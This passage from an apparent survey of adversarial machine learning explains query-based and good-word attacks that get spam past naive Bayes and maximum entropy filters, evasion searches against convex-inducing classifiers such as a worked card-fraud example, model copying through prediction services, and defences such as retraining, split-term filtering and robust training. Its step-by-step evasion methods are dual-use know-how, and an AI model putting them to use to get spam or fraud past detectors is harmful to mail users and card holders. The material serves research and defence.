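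Lowd and Meek conclude that 150 words or fewer will get half of the blocked spam past either filter. This holds only if the spammer uses the right word list for each filter. With the Reuters list, he needs 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy, and without feedback he cannot know which list is better. With the spoken English list, he needs 159 or 256 words, depending on the filter.

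### Choosing words with test messages

In an *active* attack, the spammer can use membership queries. Both of Lowd and Meek's active attacks begin with FindWitness, which finds two messages that differ by a single word, one just above the threshold and the other just below it.

The **First-N** attack tests each dictionary word by adding it to the message that the filter only just blocks. If the message then gets through, the word is good, and the attack stops after finding N good words. The attack can fail if the two starting messages differ by a word with a very large weight, because no other single word may be strong enough to change the label. The spammer can try again with a different pair.

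The **Best-N** attack looks for the strongest good words. It first sorts the dictionary into good and spammy words, by adding each word to both starting messages. It then uses the spammy words as weights on a scale. The spammer adds a spammy word to the barely blocked message, then adds each good word separately. If the message gets through, the good word outweighs the spammy one. If the filter still blocks it, the good word is weaker. (The paper's prose reverses the two outcomes, but its pseudocode has them right.)

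For example, suppose a test message scores 0.05 above the toy filter's threshold and contains none of the filter's four good words. First-N tries the words in alphabetical order, and each one alone gets the message through. If the spammer stops after two, he has "lab" and "meeting". Their combined weight of −2.3 is not enough to close the advertisement's gap of 3.0, so he also needs "regards".

To find the two strongest words with Best-N, a spammer might first add "discount", which has a weight of +1.0, to the message. "Thesis", "meeting" and "lab" each outweigh it, but "regards" does not, so he discards "regards". He then tries "pills", at +1.5, which only "thesis" outweighs, so "thesis" goes on his final list. "Meeting" outweighs a third spammy word, at +1.12, but "lab" does not, so he adds "meeting" to the list. Together, "thesis" and "meeting" get the advertisement through the filter.

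Lowd and Meek ran each attack 100 times on each filter, with a dictionary of 23,000 words. Their best results for getting half of the blocked spam through were:

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Sorting the dictionary accounts for up to 46,000 of the Best-N queries, since each word needs two tests. Lowd and Meek suggest that the spammer could avoid many of these queries by testing only words with very high or very low frequency ratios.

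### Why the more accurate filter was easier to beat

At the same rate of blocked legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But even the crude First-N attack needed fewer words against the maximum entropy filter than Best-N needed against naive Bayes.

The difference between the maximum entropy and naive Bayes filters lies in their extreme weights. Good features had almost the same average weight in both, −0.023 for maximum entropy and −0.024 for naive Bayes, but the strongest had a weight of −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter and −0.13 in naive Bayes. Disguising the median blocked spam message would take two features with a weight of −0.63 or eight with a weight of −0.13. Maximum entropy training can put heavy weight on a few very informative words, which helps on ordinary mail but also gives an attacker a short list of words to look for.

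A spammer needs feedback to exploit this fully. In the passive attacks, naive Bayes was the easier filter to beat with three of the four frequency ratio lists. A filter's vulnerability therefore depends on how easily the attacker can find its strongest words, as well as on how strong they are.

Lowd and Meek also tried to reduce the large weights directly. Their maximum entropy training included a prior that penalises weights far from zero. When they tightened this prior from a variance of 0.1 to 0.01, the active attacks needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many queries. The filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. They expected an even tighter prior to help further but to reduce accuracy on ordinary mail. Globerson and Roweis later spread the weight over more features by training against the worst possible feature deletions.

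### Retraining and noisy answers

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They split their 10,000 test messages in half and added random words from a list of 1,000 good words to each spam message in the first half until it got through. If 100 words were not enough, they left the message unaltered. They then added several copies of this half to the original training data, retrained the filters and tested them on the other half.

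Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam under the First-N attack and 87% less under the Best-N attack. Maximum entropy blocked over 99% less under each attack. After retraining, maximum entropy blocked 0.15% less spam under the Best-N attack than the original filter had blocked without an attack. In the other three cases, the retrained filters performed slightly better than the original filters had without an attack.

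The retrained filters' recovery is impressive, but the test favoured them. The experiment did not include a spammer who searches for new words after the filter changes, and Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" the provider can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists. A spammer who did search again could set off the oscillation of word weights that Dalvi and colleagues saw in repeated play. Lowd and Meek also chose the number of copies that gave the best results on the test data, which probably makes the retrained filters look somewhat better than they would on new mail.

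Retraining a filter to correct its mistakes can also make it block legitimate mail. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, sent POPFile three spam messages with the words "thanks", "next" and "end" repeated 1,000 times each. POPFile let them through, and after the user corrected it, it blocked an ordinary email that thanked its recipient and promised to look at something next week. The researchers had picked the three words to match that email, but they argue that a spammer who sent hundreds of messages could find such words by chance.

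The filter could also give some wrong answers on purpose. The spammer can overcome random errors by repeating each test. If the provider instead added errors only near the threshold, where the spammer's tests are most informative, inconsistent answers would show him that a message is close to the threshold, which is what he wants to know. In both cases, the provider also misclassifies real mail. Lowd and Meek did not test these defences, but they expected them to do little more than increase the number of queries.

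They were also sceptical about detecting lists of unrelated words, because a spammer can search the web for ordinary paragraphs that contain the good words he needs.

### Splitting the message into parts

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam*, tried to stop innocent words from cancelling out suspicious ones by dividing each email into parts and calling it spam if at least one part was spam. Their filter uses logistic regression to estimate the probability that each part is legitimate, then multiplies these probabilities:

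P(legit | message) = Π P(legit | part)

They learned the weights from whole messages labelled as spam or legitimate, without labelling the parts.

Split-term, the most successful of their four methods, sorts a message's words into spammy, neutral and innocent groups according to how often they occur in the spam and legitimate training mail. Suppose the spammy words in an advertisement have a 5% probability of being legitimate, ignoring the neutral group for simplicity. Any good words the spammer adds go into the innocent group. Even if that group's probability of being legitimate reaches 100%, the probability for the whole message cannot exceed 5%.

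Another method, split-half, cuts the message in the middle, on the chance that the good words are all at one end. Split-projection and split-subtraction each derive two versions of the message by comparing its word counts with those of typical spam and typical legitimate mail.

Jorgensen and colleagues used 36,674 emails from a public collection, divided into 11 periods. They trained each filter on one period and tested it on the next, after adding up to 500 good words to half of the spam. They drew the words at random from a list of 1,000. The table shows recall, the share of spam that each filter caught, with the threshold set so that 90% of blocked messages really were spam:

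| Filter | Recall, no words added | Recall, 500 words added |
|---|---|---|
| Split-term | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Split-half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Split-projection | 0.938 | 0.607 |
| Split-subtraction | 0.974 | 0.565 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Support vector machine | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |

Only half the spam was disguised, so a filter that caught all the untouched messages and none of the disguised ones would have a recall of 0.500. By this measure, naive Bayes almost completely failed, while split-term still caught most of the disguised spam. Split-term did this without training on attacked mail and, unlike the 2004 defence, without calculating which words the spammer would choose.

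A simpler filter that kept only the spammy group was unaffected by good words, but its recall never rose above 0.757. Good words evidently help to distinguish real mail from spam, and split-term loses only some of that information.

Split-term did much worse against a spammer with perfect knowledge, who knew every good word among the filter's 500 features and added them all to every spam message. Its recall fell to 0.743 and its precision to 0.772. The undivided filters caught less than 6% of the spam, but Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes. Split-half was also sensitive to where the words were placed, and its recall fell from 0.673 to 0.506 when the spammer scattered the 500 words through the message instead of putting them at the end. The experiments did not cover spammers who misspell or replace their suspicious words, a tactic that would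 attack the part of the message that split-term relies on.

Jorgensen and colleagues also confirmed that training on spam padded with good words helps ordinary filters. Adding 10 good words to half of the training spam raised the recall of logistic regression under the 500-word attack by 32%. With 30 words added in training, padding began to make spam easier to catch. But the good words added to the training and test messages came from the same list, and the researchers stress that a spammer may use different ones in practice.

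### What a word list is worth

An active attack is more worthwhile when the filter protects more people. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages a reasonable number to send if they get 10 million spam messages delivered. If a filter guards only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 tests might be too many.

Against a maximum entropy filter, Best-N needs 11 fewer words per message than First-N but about 65,000 more queries. A spammer would prefer it only if they valued shorter messages highly or sent a great many of them.

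Global filters, such as those trained on Hotmail data, are therefore the natural target, because one word list works for every account and the spammer can open his own account to test it. Graham-Cumming argued in 2006 that providers can trivially defeat active attacks by denying spammers any feedback, for example by blocking web bugs and delivery error messages. This works for a personal filter, which the spammer can't observe in any other way, but at a large provider he can still check his own inbox.

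Repeating one common word could defeat personal filters such as POPFile. Guillion and Graham-Cumming found that, for long-time users, between 50% and 80% of the 100 most common English words that POPFile did not ignore leaned towards legitimate mail. Most leaned only slightly, but POPFile counted every repetition separately. "One" was about 1.15 times as likely to indicate legitimate mail as spam, so 1,000 repetitions multiplied the odds that a message was legitimate by 1.15 a thousand times. This outweighed everything else in a pharmacy advertisement. A spammer who repeated one common word could therefore expect to reach more than half of such users without querying their filters. Limiting how often a word counts in one message would stop the attack.

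There is less evidence that spammers used methods like these. After reviewing the published attacks in 2006, Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning Bayesian filters was real, "but either impractical or defeatable". His review covered experiments by researchers, whom he urged to find the attacks that worked before spammers did. He noted that companies selling other kinds of filter tended to say the attacks worked, while those selling Bayesian filters said they didn't.

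Spammers were putting more effort into their messages. An analysis of Hotmail spam in the conference notes on the Apache wiki found that the average number of tricks per message rose from 1.33 in 2003 to 1.73 in 2004. Links to respectable websites, added as a kind of good word, went from absent to 10% of spam. One spammer replied to a message that his target had posted on a public mailing list and quoted it in full, so that the spam contained the target's own words. This trick, which a participant in *spam classification breaker* had seen only rarely, gave the spammer something close to a personal word list without any queries.

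## Query attacks beyond linear classifiers

Lowd and Meek's attack on continuous features works because a linear classifier's boundary is straight. Once the thief in the card fraud example has measured the weights near one point, he knows them everywhere. Many detectors have bent or curved boundaries, so he learns little about the rest of the boundary from measurements at one point. Nelson and colleagues showed in 2010 that an attacker can often still find an evasion that requires only small changes.

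### Convex on one side

Their results cover convex-inducing classifiers, which divide the space of instances into two regions, at least one of them convex. A region is convex if the straight line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. When instances have two features, they are points on a plane, where a disc is convex but a ring is not. If a detector accepts everything inside a disc and blocks everything outside, only the region it accepts is convex. A linear classifier divides the plane along a straight line, so both of its regions are convex.

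The family includes anomaly detectors that accept whatever lies within a fixed distance of typical behaviour, and some combinations of linear tests. If a detector combines two linear tests, its malicious region is convex when it blocks only purchases that both tests flag, and its innocent region is convex when a flag from either test is enough to block a purchase.

As in the ACRE problem, the attacker can query any point and the classifier never changes. He knows one innocent instance and wants an evasion whose cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. The problem assumes that features can take any real value.

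### Searching in several directions at once

Suppose the malicious region is convex and the attacker's cost is a weighted sum of his changes. With two features, the instances that cost C form a diamond around the one he would most like to send. Each of the four corners changes only one feature, and every other point on the diamond is a weighted average of corners. If the classifier blocks all four corners, then by convexity it blocks the whole diamond, so no evasion costs C or less. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has an evasion that costs C.

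With D features there are 2D corners, so 2D queries are enough to tell whether the minimum cost lies above or below C. Nelson and colleagues build a binary search on this test and call it multi-line search, because it searches along all 2D directions at once.

Suppose the card fraud detector now has a second test and blocks a purchase only if it scores above 20 and includes more than $250 of gift cards. The thief still wants $800 of electronics and $400 of gift cards, and changing them by $100 still costs him 1 and 2 respectively. He knows an accepted purchase with a cost of 12 and knows that no evasion costs less than 1. Each round tries the geometric mean of his current bounds:

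| Cost tried | Change to the purchase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3.46 | $346 more electronics | blocked |
| 3.46 | $173 more gift cards | blocked |
| 3.46 | $346 less electronics | blocked |
| 3.46 | $173 less in gift cards | accepted |
| 1.86 | $93 less in gift cards | blocked |
| 2.54 | $127 less in gift cards | blocked |
| 2.97 | $148 less in gift cards | blocked |
| 3.21 | $160 less in gift cards | accepted |

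After the fourth query, the thief can drop the three directions in which the detector blocked him, because convexity implies that the detector also blocks every smaller change in them. He stops at a cost of 3.21. The last blocked query ruled out any evasion at a cost of 2.97 or less, so he is within 10% of the true minimum, which is 3.

The search never takes more than 2D·L queries, where L is the number of steps in the binary search. That would be 20 here, but the thief needed only eight because he could drop most directions at once. He cannot do this if the boundary is about equally far away in every direction. Nelson and colleagues therefore give a variant that takes about √L steps along one direction before checking the others. It needs at most

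L + (2⌈√L⌉ + 1) · 2D

queries, which is on the order of L + √L·D. The improvement matters only to an attacker who wants a very precise answer. With 1,000 features and a thousandfold range of possible costs, getting within 10% of the minimum takes 7 steps, and both methods guarantee about 14,000 queries. Getting within 0.02% takes 16 steps, and the guarantee falls from 32,000 queries to about 18,000.

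Nelson and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, since any method needs at least max(D, L) queries. An attacker who has made fewer than D queries has left some direction unexplored, and the boundary might be very close in that direction.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* also covers attackers who start with less information. If the attacker has no lower bound on the cost, he can find one with on the order of L + D extra queries, provided one exists. If he has no innocent instance, he can try rapidly increasing costs until the classifier accepts something. He leaves out any feature he must not change. The guarantee no longer holds if he can change some features at no cost, because a free evasion might lie arbitrarily far away.

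The paper proposes a shortcut for linear classifiers, but it can fail. The shortcut searches only in directions leading from the preferred instance towards the known innocent one, which removes up to half the directions. Suppose the thief faces the original detector, without the second test, and the accepted purchase he knows is $900 of electronics with no gift cards. The shortcut then tries only more electronics or fewer gift cards, and finds an evasion with a cost of 5.3. Cutting electronics would have cost 4. Searching in both directions for every feature avoids the problem.

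### A random walk through the innocent region

The corner test doesn't work if only the innocent region is convex. Suppose the attacker's preferred instance is at (0, 0) and the detector accepts only a disc of radius 1 around (3, 3). No change to a single feature, however large, moves the instance into the disc. The smallest change that evades detection moves both features by about 2.3, for a total change of 4.6.

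For this case Nelson and colleagues adapt a method that Dimitris Bertsimas and Santosh Vempala published in 2004 for optimising over a region that an algorithm can explore only by queries. The attacker picks a cost C and asks whether the innocent region contains anything that costs C or less:

1. He starts from innocent points and takes a random walk. At each step he chooses a random direction, uses queries to find how far the innocent region extends that way, and jumps to a random point within it. After enough steps, his position is close to a uniformly random point of the region.
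2. He collects many such points. If one costs C or less, he has his evasion.
3. Otherwise, he averages half of the points to estimate the centre of the region. He then cuts the region through that centre and discards the side that cannot contain a cheaper instance. He needs no queries to place the cut because he knows his own cost function.
4. He repeats the walk in what is left. Each cut removes at least a third of the volume with high probability, so the remaining region soon becomes too small to be likely to contain an evasion at cost C.

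A binary search over C then finds a near-minimal evasion. The method requires the innocent region to have some thickness in every direction, and it can fail with a small probability.

The number of queries grows with D⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors, because there are on the order of D cuts, each cut needs on the order of D random points, and each point takes on the order of D³ steps. If the constants were 1, 10 features would take 100,000 queries and 100 features would take 10 billion, or over 300 years at one query per second. Multi-line search would need at most 1,400 queries for 100 features and 7 steps. Both methods count as efficient because their bounds are polynomial, but only multi-line search looks usable with many features. An attacker who doesn't know which region is convex can run both.

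### How the cost measure changes the difficulty

So far the cost has been a weighted sum of changes. *Query Strategies* generalises it to

A(x) = (Σ cᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

where xᴬ is the attacker's preferred instance and cᵢ is the relative cost of changing feature i. If every cᵢ is 1 and the attacker changes two features by 3 and 4, the cost is 7 for p = 1. For p = 2 it is the straight-line distance, 5. As p grows towards infinity, the cost approaches the largest single change, 4.

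The choice of p matters when the malicious region is convex. For p = 2, the instances of equal cost form a sphere instead of a diamond. With D features, the axes meet this sphere at 2D points. If the classifier blocks all of these points, convexity guarantees only that it also blocks the diamond between them, which leaves most of the sphere unchecked. The largest sphere inside that diamond has a radius 1/√D times that of the original, so with 100 features the attacker can only be sure of getting within a factor of about 10 of the minimum cost.

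He could search in more directions, but he would need too many. The paper proves that for p = 2 any algorithm needs at least

α^((D−2)/2) queries, where α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)

in the worst case. To get within 10% of the minimum, this is about 1,100 queries for 10 features, 7 million for 20 and 10³⁷ for 100. An attacker who accepts twice the minimum cost still needs more than a million queries for 100 features.

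The results for the different cost measures are:

| Cost measure | Only the malicious region is known to be convex | Only the innocent region is known to be convex |
|---|---|---|
| p < 1 | polynomial, by multi-line search | no general method, because the cost is not convex |
| p = 1 | polynomial, by multi-line search | polynomial, by random walk |
| p = 2 | exponential for any fixed ε | polynomial, by random walk |
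| p = ∞ | exponential for ε < 1, polynomial for ε > D − 1 | polynomial, by random walk |

For p = ∞ and a convex malicious region, the paper leaves open whether an efficient method exists between those two values of ε. Other values of p above 1 have a similar gap. Only p = 1 has an efficient method for both kinds of region at every level of accuracy.

The exponential bounds give the operator of a spam filter little assurance. They do not cover costs with p = 1, such as the number of edits a spammer makes, which the paper calls a natural measure for email. The bounds also describe the worst-case convex region, and a particular detector may be much easier to evade.

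### Evading a classifier without copying it

After his eight queries, the thief has a nearly optimal purchase, but he has found only the part of the boundary he needs and still doesn't know how the detector weighs electronics against gift cards. Lowd and Meek's thief estimated every weight before choosing how to change his purchase.

Nelson and colleagues consider this gap between copying a classifier and evading it an important part of their result. Luis Rademacher and Navin Goyal proved in 2009 that copying the boundary of an arbitrary convex region can take a number of queries exponential in the number of features. For p = 1, finding a nearly optimal evasion takes only polynomially many. A defender therefore cannot assume that a classifier that is hard to copy is also hard to evade.

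"Copying" here means reproducing the boundary accurately everywhere. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, use a weaker definition and reach an apparently opposite conclusion. Their attacker succeeds if his copy rarely disagrees with the original on instances drawn from the same distribution as the defender's data. They prove that he can do this efficiently whenever the defender's classifier comes from an efficiently learnable family. The defender's labels follow a rule in that family, so an attacker who collects enough labelled instances can use the same kind of learning algorithm to recover a close approximation.

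They tested this on the Enron email collection with naive Bayes and support vector machines. The attacker trained on the labels the defender's classifier assigned. The results broadly matched the theory. The support vector machine was easier to copy, which they attribute to its being the more effective learner, since an algorithm that helps the defender find a good rule also helps the attacker recover it.

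Vorobeychik and Li present their theorem as a significant generalisation of the ACRE results and, for practical purposes, as an answer to which classifiers are easy to evade. But a copy that classifies nearly all ordinary mail correctly may still misclassify the one padded advertisement that a spammer needs. The filter that delivers only two messages is easy to learn in their sense, but can take exponentially many queries to evade. As in Angluin's example of the single special string, a message too rare to appear in the learner's sample hardly affects the copy's accuracy. Either copying or evasion can therefore be the harder task, depending on the classifier and on what counts as a copy.

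### Combinations of linear classifiers

The 2010 algorithms do not cover yes-or-no features such as words. Xiao, Stibor and Eckert (2012), in *Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers*, extended evasion to linear classifiers with more than two classes and gave an efficient algorithm that approximates the best disguise. Stevens and Lowd (2013), in *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers*, studied unions and intersections of half-spaces, where a half-space is everything on one side of a linear boundary.

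With yes-or-no features, two linear tests can produce a very hard problem. A linear test can single out one message by giving a weight of −1 to each word in the message and +1 to every other word. That message then has the lowest possible score, and a threshold just above that score makes the test accept only that message. If a filter blocks everything that two such tests both flag, it delivers exactly two messages, which is the hard case from the previous paragraphs. The filter's malicious region is convex, but that doesn't help the spammer, because the instances that multi-line search would query don't correspond to real emails.

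Other combinations are no harder to attack than a single linear classifier. Suppose one test looks only at words in the subject line and another only at words in the body, and the filter blocks a message if either test flags it. A delivered message has passed both tests. If a spammer starts from one and changes a word in the body, it still passes the subject test, so he knows that any change in the label comes from the body test. Lowd and Meek's algorithm for yes-or-no features works here without modification. Their factor-of-two argument applies to the changes in each part separately, and therefore to the total. Combining classifiers is thus not generally a good defence. Lowd summarises the 2013 results as evidence that non-linear classifiers can also be vulnerable to attacks like those on linear ones.

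### Choosing a classifier at random

A defender who has several classifiers could also pick one at random for each message. Vorobeychik and Li analysed how well an attacker can copy such a scheme. Suppose there are two classifiers, the defender uses one of them with probability p, and they disagree on a share Δ of ordinary instances. Even with unlimited data, the attacker's best copy among the candidate classifiers will be wrong with probability

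Δ · min(p, 1 − p)

The defender maximises this error by using each classifier half the time. But two accurate classifiers cannot disagree often. If each is wrong about 5% of mail, they disagree on at most 10%, and the attacker's copy is wrong at most 5% of the time. In the Enron experiments, Vorobeychik and Li trained two classifiers on separate halves of the feature set. Choosing between them at random made copying less accurate, but this effect shrank as the defender trained on more data and the two classifiers became more alike.

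Attackers copy a classifier in order to attack it, so the researchers also modelled the attack itself. In a targeted attack, the attacker crafts an instance that evades one of the two classifiers. If the defender uses the other one, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ. The best defence is again to use each classifier half the time, which reduces the attacker's chance of success to 1 − Δ/2. For the two filters above, that is still at least 95%. Less accurate classifiers could disagree more often and stop more attacks, but the researchers do not recommend deploying them. They take the result as a sign of the limits of considering only targeted attacks.

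The 1 − Δ term rests on a strong assumption, that the other classifier is no more likely to disagree about the crafted instance than about an ordinary message. An instance that barely evades one classifier may be unusual enough for the other to catch it. Conversely, an attacker who can find an instance that fools both classifiers always succeeds, so choosing between them at random gives no protection.

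For indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of instances, the defender should usually use the more accurate classifier. Vorobeychik and Li place spam closer to this type and targeted phishing closer to targeted attacks, so their model gives a provider little reason to randomise against bulk advertising. Their conclusions apply to two classifiers and an attacker who moves once. The model does not account for the extra queries that an attacker still searching for an evasion would need if the classifier's answers were inconsistent.

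Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, show that finding the best single instance to use against several classifiers is NP-hard in general, even when the attacker knows them all and they are linear with two classes. They treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which the attacker also randomises, and their approximate methods worked on image classification tasks. A defender should therefore not rely on the difficulty of the exact problem, just as the hardness of the knapsack problem did not protect the 2004 filter.

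Weak attacks can also make randomised classifiers look safer than they are. Gnecco-Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2023), in *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers*, argue that existing attacks are poorly suited to randomised mixtures and lack two properties that a good attack should have. They designed a new attack with theoretical guarantees for binary linear classifiers. Withstanding an older attack is therefore weak evidence that a mixture is robust.

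### Prediction services and neural networks

Copying models became a practical concern once companies began to sell predictions from them over the internet. An attacker may want the model itself, for instance to avoid paying for each prediction, and have no use for an evasion. In 2016, Florian Tramèr and colleagues generalised Lowd and Meek's algorithm to copy models through such services.

A service that returns a probability with each label reveals much more than a membership query, which returns only the label. For logistic regression, the log odds are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so each answer gives a linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. With n features, n + 1 suitably chosen queries determine the whole model if the reported probabilities are exact. An attacker who sees only labels has to search for the decision boundary first.

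Research on evasion using only labels has also continued, usually against neural networks. As in the earlier algorithms, the attacker generally starts from an instance that already has the label he wants and moves it closer to his preferred instance, keeping only changes that preserve the label. But neither class's region has to be convex in a neural network, so the 2010 guarantees do not apply, and a search can stop at an evasion that is closer to the preferred instance than nearby evasions are but much farther from it than the closest one possible.

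Lower bounds on the number of queries exist for some classifiers outside the convex-inducing family, though under specific assumptions about the data. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each instance the label of the closest training example. On one simple two-dimensional distribution, the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the training set. Such a classifier can have a very irregular boundary, and an attacker who has learned one stretch of it still knows little about the next.

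## Worst-case and simultaneous-move models of the attacker

A defender preparing a classifier for attack has to assume something about what the attacker wants. Dalvi and colleagues gave their spammer an exact payoff and exact costs. A simpler assumption is that the attacker wants to harm the learner as much as possible within a fixed limit. This makes the contest a zero-sum game, in which the learner can play minimax without knowing what a delivered message is worth to the spammer.

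### Training against the worst deletion

Globerson and Roweis let the attacker delete up to K features from each instance by setting their values to zero. He knows the classifier and can delete different features from different instances. Let y be +1 for a spam message and −1 for a legitimate one, and let the classifier call a message spam if w·x is positive. An ordinary support vector machine measures its error on a message by the hinge loss:

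[1 − y(w·x)]₊

where [a]₊ means a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss is zero if the score is on the correct side of the threshold by at least 1, and it grows by one unit for every unit by which the score falls short. Globerson and Roweis replace it with the loss after the most damaging deletion:

max [1 − y · Σ wⱼxⱼ(1 − αⱼ)]₊, where each αⱼ is 0 or 1 and Σ αⱼ = K

Here αⱼ is 1 if the attacker deletes feature j. His best response is easy to find. Feature j contributes y·wⱼ·xⱼ towards the correct label, so he deletes the K features that contribute most. If s is the sum of their contributions, the loss after the deletion is [1 − y(w·x) + s]₊. The learner then chooses the weights that minimise

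½‖w‖² + C · Σ [1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + sᵢ]₊

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and C determines how much errors count relative to large weights.

Suppose two filters both catch a spam message with a score of 4.0, the first because three words contribute 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, and the second because four words contribute 1.0 each. The worst single deletion lowers the scores to 2.0 and 3.0, and neither filter has any loss because both scores are still above 1. If the attacker can delete two words, the first filter's score falls to 0.5, for a loss of 0.5, while the second filter's score falls to 2.0, with no loss. Training against deletions therefore spreads the weight over more words.

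The ‖w‖² term in an ordinary support vector machine also favours evenly spread weights, but it does so regardless of the data. The deletion term penalises a large weight only when it makes the classification of a particular training message depend on a few features.

The sum s depends on which features the attacker picks, but Globerson and Roweis show that a small linear program gives the same value. The training problem then becomes a quadratic program that standard software can solve. It has roughly one variable for every feature of every training instance, so 1,000 messages and 1,000 words produce about a million variables, compared with about 2,000 for a support vector machine. Globerson and Roweis considered problems of this size feasible.

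They also considered an attacker who must delete the same K features from every instance. This assumption is less pessimistic, but they found no efficient way to solve the resulting problem unless there are few enough combinations of features to try them all.

Unlike the spammers in the earlier models, the deletion attacker cannot add words such as "thesis" to an advertisement, only remove words such as "pills". He can also delete good words from legitimate mail, which no real spammer can do. Defending against these deletions may still help against good-word attacks. To classify legitimate messages correctly after they lose their best words, the learner has to rely on many moderately good words instead of a few very strong ones, so a spammer has to add more good words to get past the filter.

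### Tests of feature deletion

Globerson and Roweis first tested their method on artificial data with 20 features, one much more informative than the rest. As they deleted that feature from more of the test instances, an ordinary support vector machine's error rose, while the error of their robust classifier, trained with K = 1, stayed roughly constant.

They then trained classifiers to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, using 50 examples of each digit and deleting up to 150 of the 784 pixels from each test image. The robust classifier again lost less accuracy. In training, the imagined attacker chose his deletions well, for example by making a five look as much as possible like a three.

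For spam, they used the Spambase collection and 5,000 emails from one researcher's mailbox, again with only 50 training messages. On Spambase, the robust filter beat the support vector machine even when they deleted nothing. They suggest this was because the mail may have changed over time or the support vector machine may have overfitted the small sample. On the personal mail, the robust filter did better up to about 20 deletions, after which both filters did no better than always guessing the more common class.

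The researchers deleted test features at random, so none of these tests included an attacker who chose the worst features. They tuned both K and the support vector machine on separate data with the same number of deletions as the test data. This was fair to both methods, but a provider wouldn't know in advance how many words spammers would remove. For one pair of digits with 50 pixels deleted, the best K was only 25, presumably because random deletions do less harm than the worst ones.

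### Budgets and other changes

In *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008), each feature has a value, and the attacker can delete any set of features whose total value stays within a budget N. The attacker knows the classifier and chooses a new set for each instance. The learner caps the size of each weight, which stops it from relying heavily on one feature and compensating with small weights elsewhere. It must also classify an instance more confidently when more of its features remain, to prepare for weaker attacks as well as the strongest one.

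Dekel and Shamir ran a simple demonstration on 1,000 artificial instances. They flipped 20% of the labels at random, so that no classifier could do much better than 20% error from the ordinary features, and then added two features that each contained the correct answer. When they deleted both from the test data, a support vector machine had an error of 47.7%, almost as bad as random guessing. The robust classifier's error was 22%, but they had specified that those two features were especially valuable and set a budget that covered losing both.

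They also tested spam and digit classifiers against an attacker who deleted the most valuable features of each test instance until his budget ran out. This attacker is much closer to the one in the model than random deletion is, and their methods made clearly fewer errors than a support vector machine. In an extension, the attacker replaces features with random noise instead of deleting them. He chooses which features to corrupt but not their new values, so he still cannot pick good words.

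*Convex Learning with Invariances*, by Teo, Globerson and colleagues, allows any set of changes as long as a program can find the worst one. During training, the program finds the version of a message that is most damaging for the current classifier, adds it to the cases the classifier must handle, and retrains the classifier. The set of changes could include misspellings such as "V1agra", but the researchers warn that too many edits can turn "Viagra" into "diagram".

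In their spam experiment, the attacker could multiply the counts of up to K words by a factor between two limits. Deletion is the special case in which the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 1. They trained on 4,000 emails and tested on 7,500:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary hinge loss | 74.75% |
| Worst deletion of up to 14 words | 81.73% |
| Worst rescaling of up to 10 words, by a factor of 0.5 to 8 | 83.71% |

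The researchers chose the limits on separate tuning data and did not disguise the test messages, so the improvement reflects ordinary differences between the training and test mail. Their attacker can repeat a good word already in the message but cannot add a new one, because multiplying a count of zero leaves it at zero.

### Why a fraudster is not the worst case

In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer dropped the assumption that the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. *Prediction Games* (Brückner, 2012) gives the example of a fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details and an email provider that wants to catch as much spam as possible while blocking almost no legitimate mail. These goals conflict but are not exact opposites, so preparing for the worst case can reduce accuracy for no benefit.

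A phishing email, for instance, needs a link to the fraudulent site. If this link is the filter's strongest evidence, the worst-case attacker deletes it first, so training moves weight from the link to less reliable features. The filter therefore gives up some of its best evidence to guard against a change that a real fraudster wouldn't make, because the email earns him nothing without the link.

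Tighter limits on the attacker would solve this particular problem. In Dekel and Shamir's model, the defender could give the link a value above the whole budget, so the attacker could never delete it. But a limit only separates possible changes from impossible ones. It cannot represent a spammer who would tone down his sales pitch to get many more messages delivered, but not to get only a few more through.

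### Separate costs for the learner and the senders

Brückner and colleagues therefore give each player a cost function. The learner chooses the weights w. The other player, the data generator, stands for all senders of email, legitimate as well as abusive. It changes the training sample D into a new sample Ḋ, which represents how future mail will differ from past mail. Using L for the learner and G for the data generator, their costs are

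θ_L(w, Ḋ) = Σ c_L,i · ℓ_L(w·ẋᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ_L · Ω_L(w)

θ_G(w, Ḋ) = Σ c_G,i · ℓ_G(w·ẋᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ_G · Ω_G(D, Ḋ)

Each sum runs over the n training emails, and ẋᵢ is email i after the senders have changed it. The loss ℓ measures how bad the email's score is for the player, and the positive factors c, which add up to 1, weight each email by its importance to the player. A provider might give a customer's order much more weight than a newsletter. Ω_L penalises complex classifiers, Ω_G penalises changes to the emails, and the constants ρ_L and ρ_G set the strength of these penalties.

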